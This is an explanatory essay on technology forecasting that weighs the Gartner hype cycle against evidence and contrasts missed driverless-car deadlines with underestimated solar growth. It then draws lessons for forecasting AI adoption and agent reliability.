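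The investor Michael Mullany did a simpler check in 2016. He reviewed all 17 emerging-technology charts that Gartner had published since 2000 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). According to Techrecipe's *8 Lessons Learned from Analyzing Technology Advances in 20 Years*, more than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts and only a few had developed as predicted. More than 50 appeared just once, and another 20% or so stayed on the charts for years without becoming mainstream. Some important technologies, such as the software that lets one server act as many, never appeared.

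Mullany's numbers don't translate directly into a failure rate. Gartner includes only a small number of technologies each year (25 in 2024), so a technology can disappear from the chart because it failed, because it succeeded or because the analysts lost interest. Podcasts, for example, appeared only once and are now widespread.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extends Mullany's work and gives the clearest estimate. Perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. If both figures describe the same group, about 50 of every 100 technologies fell into the trough, of which 20 recovered and 30 did not. The other 50 either spread without a trough or never progressed far enough to reach one.

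Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, analysed 151 technologies from Gartner's charts of 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites this work as showing that most of the technologies passed through all five stages. The data probably explain part of the disagreement. Gartner's analysts drew the charts with the curve already in mind, so a technology that moves from the peak to the trough on the charts may not have done so in reality.

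People also disagree about individual technologies. According to Techrecipe, Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few that developed as Gartner predicted. The Economist uses cloud computing as an example of a technology that spread without any euphoria or bust, and home 3D printers as one that never recovered. Because these classifications depend so much on judgement, "about a fifth" is only a rough estimate, though it would have to be very wrong for most technologies to follow the hype cycle.

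Mullany argues that the curve seems familiar because people remember that railways and the internet crashed and then changed the world, but forget the technologies that crashed and never recovered. The model is also hard to refute because the exceptions listed in Gartner's 2003 report allow for almost any outcome. Some technologies skip the peak, some become obsolete before the plateau, and some, which Linden and Fenn call "phoenix" technologies, repeatedly go back and forth between enthusiasm and disappointment. They gave AI as an example of the last kind, which fits its history of winters.

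Even recognising a trough can be difficult. Traffic to AI websites dipped between May and September 2023, but researchers quoted in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* suspect the cause was students being on holiday. Today, different uses of AI would be at different points on the curve. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and expects them to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, so agents seem to be in a trough or entering one. But 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic by March 2026, well above the 30% at which the plateau is supposed to begin.

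### Driverless cars and their missed deadlines

Between 2015 and 2019, several companies gave dates for driverless cars. Almost all the dates were too early:

| Made in | Prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk: Tesla will have complete autonomy | about 2017 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's attention |
| 2016 | Ford: a mass-produced car without a steering wheel will carry paying passengers | 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
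| 2016 | Lyft's president, John Zimmer: most Lyft rides will be in driverless cars | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| 2017 | General Motors: large-scale driverless taxi services in cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | early 2020s | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026, with all its cars |
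| 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

These forecasts were not independent, because the companies were competing for investors and engineers, and an executive who gave a later date than a rival might have seemed to be losing. Still, the companies spent billions on their plans, so they probably believed some of what they said.

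The retreat began in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold its driverless-car division in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off.

Cruise was already carrying passengers in San Francisco when a human driver hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

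### Why a good demonstration proved so little

Impressive demonstrations had existed for decades. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98.2% of about 2,850 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brake. The van was further from being driverless than that percentage might make it seem, because people still had to steer for about 50 miles, and a driverless taxi has no driver to do that.

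If a car makes one dangerous mistake every $M$ miles on average, its chance of completing a drive of $m$ miles without one is roughly

$$P = e^{-m/M}$$

In a 20-mile demonstration, a car that makes a mistake every 1,000 miles has a 98% chance of a perfect drive. A car that makes one every million miles has a 99.998% chance. The second car is 1,000 times as reliable, but an audience would almost always see both drive perfectly.

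Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to prove that a car was safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, they would have to drive this far without causing a single death:

$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

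A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Developers can also use simulations and count minor crashes, which are far more common, but they then have to assume that these results reliably predict the worst crashes.

Rare cases also differ from one another. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's car had detected the woman in Tempe more than five seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The human operator was looking at a phone. Engineers can fix a fault like this once they know about it, but the fix may not help much in the next unusual situation.

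As with benchmarks, whether driverless cars seem to be progressing depends on the scale used. Suppose engineers reduce dangerous mistakes tenfold every two years, from one in 100 miles to one in a million after eight years. The share of miles without a mistake rises from 99% to 99.9999%, which looks like a plateau, but the distance between mistakes grows 10,000-fold. A passenger who tried the car every two years might notice little change after the first improvement, yet only the last version could be close to acceptable without a driver.

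### The return of driverless taxis

Waymo continued through the whole retreat. It opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its figures show fast but fairly steady growth:

| Date | Waymo's rides per week | Average monthly increase since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
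| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 15,000 |

The figures are rounded, but they look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. This is not too surprising, because each expansion needs more cars, local preparation and often a regulator's permission. In China, Baidu reported that its service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Together the two services provided fewer than 100,000 rides a day, while Uber handled more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day in 2025.

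Driverless cars now have a safety record good enough to take seriously. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. However, the company was analysing its own cars, and the distance was still much too short to estimate the death rate precisely.

The driverless-car predictions made from 2015 to 2019 were wrong about dates and scale, but the technology kept improving. A forecaster who concluded in late 2023 that driverless taxis had failed would also have been wrong. The hype cycle would not have helped that forecaster much, because by The Economist's count most technologies in the trough stay there.

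Waymo also solved an easier problem than the one many people had imagined in 2015. Its cars operate in areas the company has prepared in advance, and they can request advice from remote staff when the software has trouble interpreting a situation. No one yet sells a car that can drive anywhere without help.

### Solar power and the opposite error

Forecasts of solar power were far too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly projected that the world would add about the same amount of solar capacity every year. The table gives three of these projections in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their full output only in strong sunlight.

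| Published | Projected total | Average additions this implied | When the world reached the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW by 2030 | 10.5 GW a year | 2016 |
| 2010 | 180 GW by 2024 | 10.5 GW a year | early 2015 |
| 2017 | 740 GW by 2022 | 73 GW a year | around the end of 2020 |

The third projection is the most telling because the IEA by then had several years of evidence that additions were growing. The world had added about 74 GW in 2016, about 50% more than in 2015, yet the IEA in effect expected the next six years to look like 2016. According to the industry association SolarPower Europe, the world added almost 600 GW in 2024 alone, more than twice the total the IEA had projected in 2009 for 2030.

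Later policy changes explain only part of the IEA's error. Its long-term projections are scenarios that show what would follow from a given set of government policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. But the 2017 figure was a five-year forecast, and it was also too low. Forecasters misjudged costs too. Rupert Way and colleagues at the University of Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about four-fifths, compared with about a quarter under the average projection.

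### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how costs fall as an industry produces more:

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $Q$ is the total amount produced so far, $c$ is the cost of one more unit, and $c_0$ and $Q_0$ are the starting values. Each time $Q$ doubles, the cost falls by a fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$. For solar panels the long-run figure is about 20%, so $b$ is about 0.32.

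The world had 23 GW of solar capacity in 2009. Reaching 736 GW takes five doublings, so the formula gives

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

and panels should cost about a third as much. In the 2009 projection, capacity would have doubled only about 3.4 times by 2030, and the cost would have fallen by about half.

A forecast of constant additions therefore also underestimates how fast costs fall. At 10.5 GW a year, the first doubling from 23 GW takes just over two years, the second more than four and the third almost nine. Because each doubling takes longer, costs in the forecast fall more and more slowly, which seems to justify the assumption that demand won't grow. In reality, cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the larger market made panels cheaper still.

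The curve doesn't explain why costs fall. In a 2006 study of solar panels, Gregory Nemet found that larger factories and more efficient panels accounted for much of the decline, and that experience in production explained only part of those changes. Growth also depended on Germany's generous subsidies, which created a large market from 2000 on, and on the enormous factories that Chinese manufacturers then built to supply it.

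The decline was not smooth either. Panel prices stopped falling for several years before 2008 because purified silicon was scarce, then fell steeply after manufacturers built more silicon plants. Someone who looked only at the years of scarcity might have said that solar power had hit a wall, as people did about pretraining in 2024.

The learning curve is a better forecasting tool than a straight line, but it predicts cost from volume, so someone still has to forecast the volume. It would also have been less useful for driverless cars, because cheaper sensors don't make a car reliable enough to drive itself.

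### What separates solar panels from driverless cars

Much of the difference comes from the consequences of failure. The owner of a failed solar panel loses a little electricity, but a driverless car that fails may kill someone, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road, as happened to Cruise. An industry whose failures are this serious has to solve most of the rare cases before it can grow, so its early demonstrations are a poor guide to when customers will be able to use the product.

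The harm a language model's mistakes can do depends on how it is used. A person who asks a chatbot for ideas can ignore a bad one. An agent that can send payments or delete files is more like a driverless car, because its mistakes may do damage before anyone notices them. Gartner cites inadequate risk controls, along with cost and unclear value, as reasons it expects companies to cancel agent projects.

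Partial success is also much easier to sell in some industries than in others. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the sunlight into electricity is a good product, but a car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs a driver, so it saves a taxi company no wages. Carmakers do sell systems that help a driver, and Waymo sells driverless rides within set areas, but both are more limited than the product companies promised.

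Language models are mostly like solar panels on this point. Programmers pay for code that they have to check, and OpenAI's agents can save researchers time even though they fail about half of the longer tasks. Driverless cars are a better comparison when the aim is to remove the person altogether. For example, the AI-run café in Stockholm lost most of its money, although the AI could no doubt do many of the individual tasks.

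It is harder to judge whether costs fall with volume for AI than for solar power. The price per million tokens fell by about 90% from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which resembles solar power's decline but is faster. However, there is no good evidence that AI prices fall by a fixed share each time use doubles. Better training methods, smaller models and better chips all contributed, and some of these gains would have come without more customers. Reasoning models also generate far more tokens per answer, so the price of a finished task falls less than the price of a token.

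Today's AI abilities may become cheap and widespread, as solar panels did, while the next improvement to the best models gets more expensive. Solar manufacturers could make the same panel millions of times and learn from each batch, but an AI company that wants a better model usually has to pay for a new and larger training run.

Driverless cars have some of this advantage too, since a software fix for one car can go to the whole fleet and every mile may reveal a new rare case. That may be why Waymo eventually succeeded where a company with only a few test cars could not, but the early deadlines were still unrealistic.

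Two technologies are too few to establish a general rule, but AI's record looks similar so far. Forecasters expected far too little revenue from AI companies in 2025, while Amodei's deadline for AI-written code was too early. Customers buy AI that is useful with supervision, so straight-line forecasts of its use may well be too low, as they were for solar power. Forecasts of when AI can do a whole job unsupervised depend on rare failures, which are hard to judge from a company's demonstrations.
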